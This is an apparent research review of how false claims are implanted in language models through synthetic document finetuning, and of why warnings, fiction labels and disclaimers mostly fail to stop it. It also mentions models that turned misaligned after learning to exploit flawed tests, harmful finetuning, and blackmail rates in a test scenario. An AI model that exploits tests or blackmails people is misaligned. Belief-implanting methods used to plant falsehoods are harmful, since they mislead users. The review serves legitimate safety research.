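Synthetic document finetuning goes much further than rewording a paragraph. It trains a model on tens of thousands of invented news articles, textbook passages and reports that treat one false claim as an ordinary fact. Researchers who use this method have also tested belief more thoroughly than the earlier insertion studies did. Their models often answered as if the claim were true, and in 2026 one team found nearly the same result when every document warned that the claim was false.

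### How synthetic document finetuning works

The method begins with a "universe context", Slocum and colleagues' term for a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. One of their contexts claims that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. It supports this with an invented researcher, an analysis of 14 million trades and a study of traders' brains. A universe context also settles questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

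A language model then lists suitable kinds of document, plans individual documents of each kind, writes them and revises them. Each document is about 500 tokens long, so the 40,000 documents for one claim total about 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues put a fixed tag at the start of each document and left the tag out of the loss. The tag and the ordinary web documents in the training mixture together made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. The researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, on 24 false claims, usually one at a time.

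They also varied the documents to find out what made them effective. Direct support for the claim and consistency with the universe context strengthened the model's belief, while realism mattered much less. Replacing invented people and institutions with well-known ones made no difference, whereas the reliability tags in the experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues did. More varied documents hardly changed the answers to direct questions but made the model much more likely to use the claim in other contexts.

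### Three tests of belief depth

One of the implanted claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model might repeat this claim without using it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues tested generality with tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. They asked for smart oven code, temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded the unclear responses.

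To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. To test internal representation, they trained a simple classifier called a probe to separate true from false statements of general knowledge using the model's internal activity, then applied it to the implanted claims.

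The model treated most of the false claims as true in all three kinds of test. It used them in related tasks, usually failed to find the error in texts that supported them, and often defended them with details from the universe context when challenged. The probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Results were weaker for claims that contradict basic science or history, which Slocum and colleagues call egregious. The model used these less often in practical tasks, gave them up more readily when challenged, and represented them less like true statements.

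A stricter probe found differences where the ordinary one did not. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, trained probes specifically to tell them apart, and tested each probe on a subject it had not been trained on. The probes detected most of the false facts, but they missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about invented earlier events. Detecting a false fact does not prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probes may have picked up on words of surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

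Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before it answered, and it changed which claim it supported in at most 10% of cases. On the cake question, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. By contrast, when a system prompt merely stated that the claim was true, Llama used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

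Even a belief that passes the behavioural tests may not guide what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) implanted in a model the view that exploiting flawed tests is acceptable. When the model later learned to exploit such tests, it still became misaligned in other ways.

### Less plausible claims need more documents

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per claim. The models typically began to answer in line with a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. By 10,000, belief in the more plausible claims was high on direct questions, while belief in egregious ones kept growing with more documents. The variety of documents also mattered more for egregious claims. For one of them, belief on open-ended questions dropped from 80% to 50% when the model trained for the same number of steps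 on 2,000 repeated documents instead of 40,000 different ones.

The probability that a model gave to a false claim before training helped predict its later belief in that claim. Slocum and colleagues measured the log probability that the model initially gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions, and this predicted later belief with an *r*² of nearly 0.6 on most measures, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility predicted belief less well.

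The less probable a claim was to the model before training, the less the model tended to believe it after. This agrees with the calculation that less likely answers need more exposures. It also counts against the view that contradiction itself makes a model more ready to believe a claim.

In tests on models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in six implanted claims stayed level or increased with model size. Larger models' additional knowledge did not protect them from documents that consistently contradicted it, perhaps because larger models also generalise better from the same amount of finetuning.

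### Disclaimers that the model recognises

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models learn to discount documents that are labelled as false. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document had been inserted to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also identified the false parts. The disclaimers reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others, even though the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

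Telling the model to pretend worked much better. In this version, the model trained on conversations with a system prompt that gave the universe context, described it as false and told the model to act as if it were true. When Slocum and colleagues removed the prompt after training, the model no longer asserted the claims. With documents instead of conversations, a similar instruction prevented belief in egregious claims but only partly in the rest. The researchers suggest that the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

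### Six false claims with extensive warnings

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) tested much more extensive warnings. The team invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. A second version of the documents had several sentences at the beginning and end warning that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. A third version also had a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

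The researchers finetuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an openly available model with 397 billion parameters, separately on each claim. To measure belief rate, they asked 50 questions of four types about each claim, including challenges to test whether the model was only repeating it.

| How the model encountered the claims | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.5% |
| Finetuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
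| Finetuning on documents with warnings at the beginning and end | 88.6% |
| Reading documents with warnings in the prompt | 15.3% |

Finetuning on documents that stated a false claim without warnings raised the belief rate by 89.9 percentage points. When the documents included warnings that the claim was false, the rate still rose by 86.1 points, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase. Repeating the warnings around every mention of the claim made little further difference. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model showed the same effect.

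The model mostly rejected the claims when the documents were in its prompt, which shows that it could understand the warnings. After finetuning, it had to answer without the documents, and it had retained mainly the claims.

### Corrections and negation inside the sentence

Mayne and colleagues next added the true version of events to the warnings. For example, a corrected document would explain that the sprinter Noah Lyles had won the race. Unlike a warning alone, a correction gives the model a competing answer to learn. The belief rate was much lower but still 39.9%, and was highest for the more plausible claims.

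Negation worked best when it was in the same sentence as the claim. For two claims, the team wrote new documents that described the claim as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief rates were 0% and 7%.

Next-word prediction may explain the difference. When a warning stands in a separate sentence, the document still contains the words "Ed Sheeran won", and training still raises their probability. The model could learn to expect those words only after a warning, but the sentence doesn't require this. In "Ed Sheeran did not win", the negation is among the words the model learns to predict, so making the sentence more probable also teaches the denial.

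The 7% came from the claim that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, works as a dentist. After training on many documents that said he did not, the model denied the claim in open-ended answers but sometimes still filled in a blank with "dentist". The team attributes this to an association between his name and dentistry. When they left words about dentistry out of the loss, the rate fell to 1.6%. The result resembles priming, because the word became more available even though the model had learned that the claim was false.

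Similarly, some web pages reprint a false story under a warning label, while others explain in their own sentences that the event did not happen. If the finetuning results carry over to these pages, the second kind would do much more to keep a model truthful.

### Fiction labels, low probabilities and forbidden behaviour

Mayne and colleagues also tested four qualifications other than warnings, including labels that called a claim fictional or gave it a 3% probability of being true. They tried each one both at the beginning and end of the document and around every sentence that mentioned the claim. The average belief rate of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller model, rose from 12.0% to more than 97% in every case. If the model had learned the 3% probability as stated, it would have continued to reject the claim.

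The same problem affected behaviour. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant gave harmful answers, each introduced by a warning that the model should not respond this way. The model became misaligned about as often as when it trained on the same conversations without warnings, especially on questions close to the training data. This did not happen with every model they tested.

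### Two ways to fit the same documents

A model could fit a document with warnings and still answer truthfully, by learning that the false sentences appear only in such documents. Mayne and colleagues tested whether training can produce this solution and whether the model keeps it. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015.

In the first phase, the researchers trained the model on documents with repeated warnings and on the original model's answers to 150 questions about the supposed eruption. These answers either denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learned to reject the claim in conversation while predicting the documents well. Its average loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12 (a drop in perplexity from about 7.4 to 3.1). A model trained without the extra answers reached the same loss.

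In the second phase, the team removed the answers and continued training on the documents alone. The belief rate rose quickly. The model had found a way to fit the documents without believing the claim, but further training without the answers moved it away from that solution. The team concludes that models have an inductive bias toward representing the claim as true, meaning that training tends to reach this solution even though another one fits the data equally well.

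The experiment is good evidence that the bias exists, but it does not explain where the bias comes from, and the paper calls its account partial. The rise in the second phase was largest for the most plausible claims, so the model's earlier knowledge seems to limit the rise somewhat.

In a short experiment reported only informally, the team put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss, and trained the model to produce a whole document as its response. The model did not come to believe the claim at all. A possible explanation is that the paragraph had already made the claim's wording easy to predict, so training on the document did little to teach the model the claim. This might also help explain why the instruction to pretend worked, since the prompt there included the whole false context. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

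### What happens to the model's signal of falsity

Sutradhar and Roger used a similar arrangement for a different purpose: to make a single model believe any statement placed between special markers in its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand statements, most of them false, and put the relevant statement between the markers before each document. They computed the loss only on the documents. They then tested the model on false statements not seen in training.

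The model learned a general tendency to accept text between the markers. The belief rate on simple questions was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after a training run on 100 statements and 0.86 after a run on 10,000.

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to test whether the models still represented the statements as false. This method identifies words that the activity in a model's middle layers makes the model more likely to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words at each layer expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken". The table gives the average count just after the model had read a statement.

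| Model | Statement between the markers | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Finetuned on documents about one false statement | The same false statement | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on documents about one false statement | A different false statement | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept marked statements | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept marked statements | False | 0.013 |

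Ordinary synthetic document finetuning removed the signal for the claim in the documents but not for other false claims. The model trained on marked statements no longer distinguished true statements from false ones, even among statements it had never seen. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so changes in how the model represents words do not alone explain the loss of the signal.

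The training also made the models less sensitive to unmarked false statements in the system prompt. When Sutradhar and Roger included such statements, the average count was 1.74 for the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained models. Adding the markers reduced the signal further, almost to zero.

The model trained to accept marked statements still asserted the false ones after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. But within the trained model, the strength of the falsity signal did not predict which statements it would keep asserting, so a weak signal does not by itself show a firm belief. The lens also detects only certain words, and the main tests used a fairly small model.

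### Why models know that Harry Potter is fiction

In the forum discussion of *Negation Neglect*, readers objected that models correctly treat Harry Potter as fictional, even though the novels describe Hogwarts as an actual school. In the finetuning experiments, labelling claims as fictional did nothing to stop models from learning them as true. The readers argued that if pretraining worked the same way, models would confuse fact and fiction much more often.

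A co-author replied that the web also contains many pages that describe Harry Potter as a character in books and films. These pages resemble negation inside the sentence, because the model learns to predict the statement that he is fictional as part of the text. In the same forum comment, the co-author recalled an experiment that is not in the paper. The team had finetuned models on equal numbers of documents that affirmed a claim and documents that negated it inside the sentence. For egregious claims, the final belief rate was near zero.

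The author gave this result from memory, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, the negations had a larger effect than frequency matching would predict, since a model that matched frequencies would give the two versions equal weight. The model's earlier knowledge presumably made it favor the denial. If a claim were plausible given that knowledge, an equal mixture might not be enough to make the model favor the denial.

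Models can also recognise a claim as fiction without a label. According to another comment from the team, Kimi K2.5 was trained on synthetic documents claiming that a huge earthquake had destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about that year, it often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning but dismissed it as the plot of a disaster film. The commenter suspected that the learning rate had been too low for the model to accept the claim fully.

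There is also evidence that finetuning makes models worse at telling fact from fiction. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) finetuned chat models on synthetic documents that described the behaviour of AI systems and mentioned invented companies and products. They then asked the models whether various people and things were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% probability of being real before finetuning and 55% afterwards, although the documents were not about him.

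They call this reality drift. Sutradhar and Roger found a milder form after finetuning models on documents about single false claims. On average, the probability the models gave to an unfamiliar invented entity being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343, but for well-known fiction it rose only from 0.002 to 0.063. A model that made such mistakes after pretraining would be very unreliable, so something in pretraining or later training must prevent them.

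### Concentrated data and high learning rates

Finetuning on one false claim leaves out most of the text used in pretraining. For example, none of the uncorrected documents about Ed Sheeran report who really won the race. In pretraining, the model would keep being trained on pages about Noah Lyles, the actual winner, and these would push it to predict the false claim only where there is a warning.

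Finetuning also typically uses a higher learning rate than most of pretraining, and Sutradhar and Roger's results show that this can matter. They tried three learning rates, and the model came to accept false statements between the markers equally well at all of them. At two and four times the lowest rate, it also asserted those statements when the markers were absent, which it did not do at the lowest rate. A lower learning rate therefore let the model limit a claim to its context, at least when the training data also included ordinary conversations without the markers.

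Mayne and colleagues agreed in the forum discussion that lower learning rates and more varied data deserve testing. They suspect that models haven't learned what such warnings imply because they have seen too few documents that contain them. A model trained on many flagged falsehoods, alongside documents that explain why those claims are false, might learn to heed the warnings. A small experiment of this kind gave mixed or negative results.

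### Small updates and full training

Another objection, raised by some readers, is that LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, which might change what a model says more than what it knows. Mayne and colleagues varied the rank of the update, which determines how many weights LoRA adds, and found stable results up to a rank of 64. Slocum and colleagues could implant false claims even at a rank of 1 if they repeated the documents ten times. These tests do not show whether training all of the model's weights would have the same effect.

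Nutter and colleagues more directly compared the effects of training a model before and after it learns to follow instructions, using synthetic documents about an AI system with a particular concern for animal welfare. They continued pretraining all the weights of the Qwen3-14B base model on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text, then trained it to follow instructions on 200,000 examples. For comparison, they trained another model on the synthetic documents after its instruction training.

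Both models treated the invented entities in the documents as real, with probabilities of about 94 to 95%. The model that had learned the documents before instruction training rated other invented entities only 5 percentage points more likely to be real than a control model did, while the model finetuned on them afterwards rated these about 30 points more likely. The model finetuned afterwards also answered only 3% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 92% for the model that learned the documents first, which is the more natural order.

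These results suggest that reality drift comes largely from finetuning a model after its instruction training, and that a model can learn false content at an earlier stage, when all the weights can change. In a further experiment that supports this, Nutter and colleagues trained an update on the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B, using five of the false claims from *Negation Neglect*, and then added the update to the chat version. The average belief rate was 82%, compared with 93% when they finetuned the chat model directly, and most of the damage to other abilities disappeared.

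Neither experiment tested documents with warnings, so they don't show whether a model would ignore warnings in pretraining. The full-weight experiment also covered only one kind of synthetic content, and its instruction training was much shorter than that of a commercial model. Longer instruction training might weaken what a model has learned from such documents. In a 120-billion-parameter model that Nutter and colleagues tested, documents about good conduct at first lowered the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 19% to 0%. After instruction training, the rate was 31.5%, compared with 37% for a model trained without the documents.

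Retracted scientific papers offer a natural test, because journals often leave the original text online with a short retraction notice. A *Negation Neglect* co-author described rough early trials in a forum comment. In some cases, models repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about its subject, but reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself. Neglecting the retraction notices would produce this behavior, but the models had probably also been trained on copies from before the retraction, which carried no warning.

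## 2025 to 2026: training on corpora that contain both the true and the false version

Most of the finetuning experiments trained the model on only one version of a claim. In pretraining, a model reads both versions while it is still learning the answer. For example, it reads some pages that name Lyon as the capital of France and far more that name Paris. Training on both versions together is therefore closer to pretraining than inserting a falsehood into a finished model is.

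The 90/10 balance suggests that a model will assign each version a probability that matches its share of the documents. Recent experiments have tested whether, and under what conditions, the model assigns the true version a higher probability than that.

### One right and one wrong solution to every problem

Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on arithmetic, factorisation, equation and differentiation problems with worked solutions. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so correct and wrong solutions were equally common. The paper was originally titled *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*; this account follows the revised version, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

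The wrong solutions contained either random or coherent errors. Random errors were plausible slips at an unpredictable step, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. They resemble scattered mistakes on the web. Coherent errors all followed one false rule for each type of problem, like a misconception that many people share. For example, one rule expands a(b + c) to ab + c, so 3(2x + 5) always becomes 6x + 5 instead of 6x + 15.

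The first version of the paper, from March 2026, compared the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution to the same problem. After training on random errors, the models usually gave the correct solution the higher probability. After training on coherent errors, they did so only about half the time. Krestnikov concluded that models give higher probability to whichever set of answers is easier to compress, and that correct answers have an advantage only when the errors are incoherent.

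### Why the pairwise comparison was misleading

The comparison had a flaw that affected only the random errors. A problem has one correct solution but about 12 possible wrong ones, and a model that can't predict which error will appear has to divide its probability among them.

Suppose that the model gives half of its probability to the correct solution and splits the other half equally among 12 wrong ones. Each wrong solution then has a probability of about 4.2%, so the correct one wins every comparison by 12 to 1, even though the model gives truth and error exactly the weight they have in the corpus. The correct solution would still win every comparison if it had only 20% and the errors shared 80%, because each wrong solution would have about 6.7%.

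The revised version therefore adds up all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

corrected share = p(correct solution) / [p(correct solution) + sum of p(each possible wrong solution)]

The neutral value is 50%, because half of the solutions in the corpus are correct. In both examples above, the pairwise score would be 100%, while the corrected share would be 50% in the first and 20% in the second.

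Coherent errors don't have this problem. One false rule produces one wrong solution, so a pairwise comparison already includes all the competition.

### Scattered errors and consistent errors

The table gives the results for random errors in the main corpus, followed by the corrected shares in a second corpus, where each problem usually had either a correct or a wrong solution. All figures are percentages.

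| Model parameters | Main corpus: comparisons won by the correct solution | Main corpus: corrected share | Second corpus: corrected share, random errors | Second corpus: corrected share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72 | 18.6 | 50.2 | 47.3 |
| 12 million | 84 | 31.6 | 57.6 | 49.2 |
| 26 million | 89 | 44.1 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| 86 million | 87 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 50.1 |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solutions gained about nine percentage points over their share of the corpus, a much smaller advantage than one would expect from the pairwise figure of 87%. Smaller models showed no such advantage in the main corpus, though some did in the second.

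A model that hasn't learned algebra gives probability to wrong solutions because it cannot work out the right one, so the low shares in the smallest models do not show a bias toward errors. In a related test, Krestnikov trained models only on correct solutions, where the corrected share should be 100%. The largest model reached 99.7%, but the smallest reached only 64.1%. A slight bias toward the truth in a small model could therefore go undetected.

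The corrected share in the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8% against coherent errors. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Among problems where both solutions had the same length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. The models did not filter out a false rule that appeared as often as the correct one.

The models followed the false rule when it was more common. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

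Adding more random errors, by contrast, did not shrink the advantage of the correct solutions. When each problem had four wrong solutions for every correct one, the neutral value fell to 20%, but the corrected share in the largest model was still 36.1%.

Splitting probability among many errors also affects what a model says. Krestnikov had the models write their own solutions by always choosing the most probable next character. The largest model solved 52.8% of the problems after training on random errors, but only 35.5% after training on coherent ones. Scattered errors leave the correct answer with no strong competitor, so a model can answer correctly more often without giving the truth more than its share of probability. The pairwise comparison was a poor measure of preference, but it did reflect this split, which affects a model's answers.

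### The case for compression

The link between prediction and compression is sound in theory. Text that a model gives high probability can be stored in fewer bits, and minimising cross-entropy loss is equivalent to minimising the expected length of the stored text. One rule explains all the correct solutions, and a single false rule is as short as the true one, but random errors each need a separate description.

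If this explained the models' behaviour, making the false system longer should have increased the correct share step by step. An early experiment only appeared to show this. Krestnikov assigned competing false rules to problems at random. The correct solution won 46.6% of comparisons with one false rule and 88.3% with ten, but the corrected share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. The additional rules divided the errors among more alternatives, which raised the pairwise score without giving the correct solution more probability.

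Another experiment used a false rule that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. In the largest model, the corrected shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so making the false rule longer did not strengthen the model's preference for the truth. The revised paper withdraws the claim that it does, and keeps compression only as a possible interpretation.

The 55.6% result is also an exception to the finding on coherent errors. A false rule that stores one number is as consistent as any other, yet the correct solutions had an advantage over it at all four model sizes, with shares of up to 63.0%. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule determine whether correct solutions have an advantage over it.

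False rules can apparently keep a model from favoring correct solutions even when they are inconsistent with each other, as long as each rule is predictable on its own. In one test, addition always came out one too high and subtraction two too low, so the two operations no longer undid each other. The smallest model still chose the correct solution in only 49.0% of comparisons.

### Errors that follow a learnable pattern

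To test predictability more directly, Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on multiplications whose wrong answers differed from the right one by varying amounts. In one corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, a pattern a model could learn. In other corpora, the choice was random or depended on a calculation the models failed to learn. Krestnikov calculated the corrected share using the same set of about 17 possible wrong answers in every condition except the single-rule one.

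| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Corrected share, range across model sizes |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation that the models did not learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the sum of two or three digits, which the models partly learned | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit, which the models learned better | 43.1–44.7% |
| By a single false rule | 49.3–50.7% |

The correct answer had an advantage when the models could not predict the error. When the errors followed a pattern the models could learn, the correct answer's share fell below the neutral value, even though the wrong answers came from the same set.

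It is less clear that the models preferred the false answers in the one-digit corpus. The 474-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 65.1% of the combined probability of that answer and the specific wrong answer that the pattern selected. If we take the averages at face value, about 43% of the total probability went to the correct answer, 23% to the selected error and 33% to the other errors. The model may simply have been less sure of its arithmetic. The corpora also used different problems, so some of the difference may come from how well the models learned to multiply.

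### From arithmetic to facts on the web

These results come from mathematics, so they are limited evidence about most factual knowledge. A model that has learned to expand brackets can work out an answer it has never seen, but it can derive that Paris is the capital of France only if other pages in the corpus mention the French government or describe a trip to the capital. When a fact is isolated, no rule gives the true answer an advantage over random errors.

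But scattered errors would still interfere less with learning such a fact than one error repeated across many pages. Similarly, the networks of Rolnick and colleagues learned to recognise digits even though random labels far outnumbered the correct ones. If 40 of 100 pages name Paris and the other 60 are split evenly among 12 other cities, Paris remains the most probable answer, but if all 60 name Lyon, Lyon becomes the most probable.

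Krestnikov also tested real text by replacing names and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs. When the replacements followed one fixed mapping throughout the corpus, the models chose the original paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons, so they again did not filter out a consistent substitution. The results for random replacements have no clear meaning, because each paragraph had so many possible false versions that even a model with no preference for the truth would choose the original nearly every time.

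The models' small size is another limitation. The largest had about three billion parameters and was trained on less than half of its corpus, in a single pass. The advantage over random errors may also depend on the network's design, since a GPT-2 model with 413 million parameters had a corrected share of 51.2%, compared with 56.8% for a newer design of almost the same size.

False claims on the web usually have consequences that conflict with other text, but most of these experiments left out such connections. In one experiment that included them, problems with coherent errors also contained checks that depended on other calculations, and the smallest model chose the correct solution in 70.9% of comparisons. Krestnikov did not measure the corrected share, so this is only a hint that connecting a consistent error to other knowledge helps a model reject it.

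### How tracking truth can lower the loss

Probes can often separate true statements from false ones with a single plane through the space of a language model's internal activity, even though next-word prediction does not favour true answers as such. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After an error, a model can therefore predict the rest of the page better by giving more probability to further errors.

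This resembles the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues, but it doesn't require truthful and untruthful sources to differ in style. The model can judge a source by comparing its claims with what the model has already learned.

For evidence from natural text, Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled as certain not to have happened. If these events were spread at random, two events from the same article would both have this label in 0.044% of cases, but the actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because an article that correctly reports that a planned strike did not take place contains such an event without making a false statement.

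Their toy model shows the incentive more clearly. Each training text has four parts, such as "France – Paris – Germany – Berlin". In a share ρ of the texts, both answers are correct. In the rest, both are random. A model that ignores the first answer can do no better than give the second correct answer a probability of about ρ every time. A model that checks the first answer can be almost certain of the second after a correct one, and spread its probability widely after a wrong one. With many possible answers, checking lowers the average loss on the second answer by

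saving = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

| Share of texts with correct answers, ρ | Saving in average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 |

The saving is greatest when reliable and unreliable texts are equally common, and it disappears if every text is reliable.

### What the toy model learned

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on texts of which 99% were correct. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and at that stage it predicted the correct second answer even when the first was wrong. A linear signal for truth appeared only after about 7,500 batches, and the model then became less confident after an error. When all the texts were correct, the fully trainable network never developed the signal.

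The mechanism compares the answer the network predicts with the answer in the text. If they match, they largely cancel, leaving a small remainder in the network's internal activity. If they differ, the remainder is larger. The network then rescales its activity to a standard size. After a match, this magnifies the next prediction and makes it more confident. After a mismatch, the remainder takes up much of the standard size, so the next prediction is less certain. The same rescaling makes the network's activity on true and false texts separable by a plane.

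"Truth" in this model means the answer that usually appears with a subject in the training data. If most texts gave Lyon as the capital of France, the signal would mark "Paris" as false. The false answers were also random, so the experiment does not show what happens when unreliable sources all contain the same error.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran two checks on the pretrained model Llama 3 8B, and the results fit the hypothesis. In the first, the model completed sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. In the second, they added three times the average difference between the model's activity for true and false statements to its activity in one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

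These checks show that false text in the prompt makes false answers more likely and that the truth signal can influence the answer. They do not show how Llama acquired the signal, and Llama may not use the toy mechanism. As with personas, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect truthful answers in unreliable contexts.

### Varying the share of false documents

The models in these experiments did not know the facts before training. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) gave mixed evidence to models that already knew the answers. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-known facts, each with a plausible false version. The larger collection they chose these facts from includes the capital of France, with Marseille as the false answer. The texts imitated news, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic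 writing, and the researchers varied the share that supported the false versions.

The models gave ambiguous answers to about 25% to 35% of questions at every level. The last column excludes these answers, on the assumption that they were 30% of the total at each level.

| Share of false documents | False answers, all questions | False answers among clear answers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
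| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% | 79–91% |

The share of false answers roughly followed the share of false documents. This is what frequency matching would predict, with perhaps a small advantage for the truth at 50%. The agreement is only approximate, since it covers an average over questions and not the probabilities for each one. But the models' earlier knowledge clearly didn't prevent them from learning the false versions. (The paper's abstract gives the figure of more than 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but its results section reports it only for the two highest levels.)

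A model's preference often stayed the same over many checkpoints, then suddenly switched to the false answer. When all the documents were false, a shift appeared after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues interpret the sudden switch as a threshold in learning. However, a gradual change could look the same, because they counted which of two answers had the higher probability. The false answer could gain steadily for a long time before it overtook the true one, as in the earlier calculation of how much a contradicted answer's probability has to change.

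Training also made the models do worse on a test of common sense, and after longer training some could no longer justify their false answers without falling into repetition. They also gave fewer correct answers when asked in Russian about texts they had read in English, but more of the errors were ambiguous, so the false facts had not fully carried over to Russian.

The training corpus was much more concentrated than pretraining data. It contained only texts about the chosen facts, several hundred for each, with no ordinary web pages. Even in the 10% condition, a model was trained on dozens of texts that supported each false claim. The experiment is good evidence that the balance between the two versions matters, but not that a model would switch to the false version if 10% of the relevant web pages were wrong.

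### Where the two versions compete

A model that has learned both versions of a fact might overwrite one with the other or keep both. To investigate which happens, Churina and colleagues used a logit lens, which converts the activity in each layer into a prediction of the next word. In their 36-layer, three-billion-parameter model, the false answers overtook the correct ones mostly between layers 25 and 36. When the researchers replaced the activity in a late layer with activity from a model trained without the false texts, the correct answer returned in up to 56.8% of cases. This worked less well when the model favoured the false answer more strongly.

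Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied the competition between conflicting versions of a fact in four models with about one to four billion parameters. They continued pretraining each model on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that differed only in the university or employer. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on only one version.

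In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies' predictions became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, predictions from the copy without conflicts kept becoming more certain, while the other copy's became less certain as the competing answer gained probability. All four models showed this pattern near the end of the network. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, so it may miss differences between the copies there.

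The researchers then tried to switch the model from one version to the other. They replaced the output of a single attention layer, a part of the network that moves information between words, with the output from the conflict-free copy. They also tested conflicts about real subjects by adding texts with a false version of a fact. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched when they replaced the output of the most effective layer.

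| Model | Invented people | Real subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9 | 42.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 27.4 |

Pham and colleagues got better results with a more precise method, which amplified the 30 attention heads (smaller units within attention layers) that most supported the desired answer. This switched between 84% and 99% of the answers about invented people, and between 48% and 78% of those about real subjects. The researchers could bring back the version the model did not normally give by strengthening signals already present in the model, so learning one version had not erased the other.

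They found no group of attention heads that resolved conflicts in general. Intervening on heads that were important in at least half of the conflicts succeeded at most 51.5% of the time for invented people and 29.3% for real subjects. They suggest that a different part of the network retrieves each version, and that the stronger signal determines the answer. A more thorough search might still find a shared mechanism, and the study did not intervene on the layers between the attention layers, which earlier research has linked to factual recall.

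On this account, the model does not check which version is true when the two signals finally compete. The wording of a question could strengthen either signal, which would fit the finding that models sometimes learn a false claim in one phrasing and answer correctly in another. Switching the models' answers was harder when the conflicts were about real subjects. In these cases, Pham and colleagues found fewer heads that supported only one of the two answers, perhaps because the models had already seen both answers in many other contexts during pretraining.

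### Why old knowledge needs repetition

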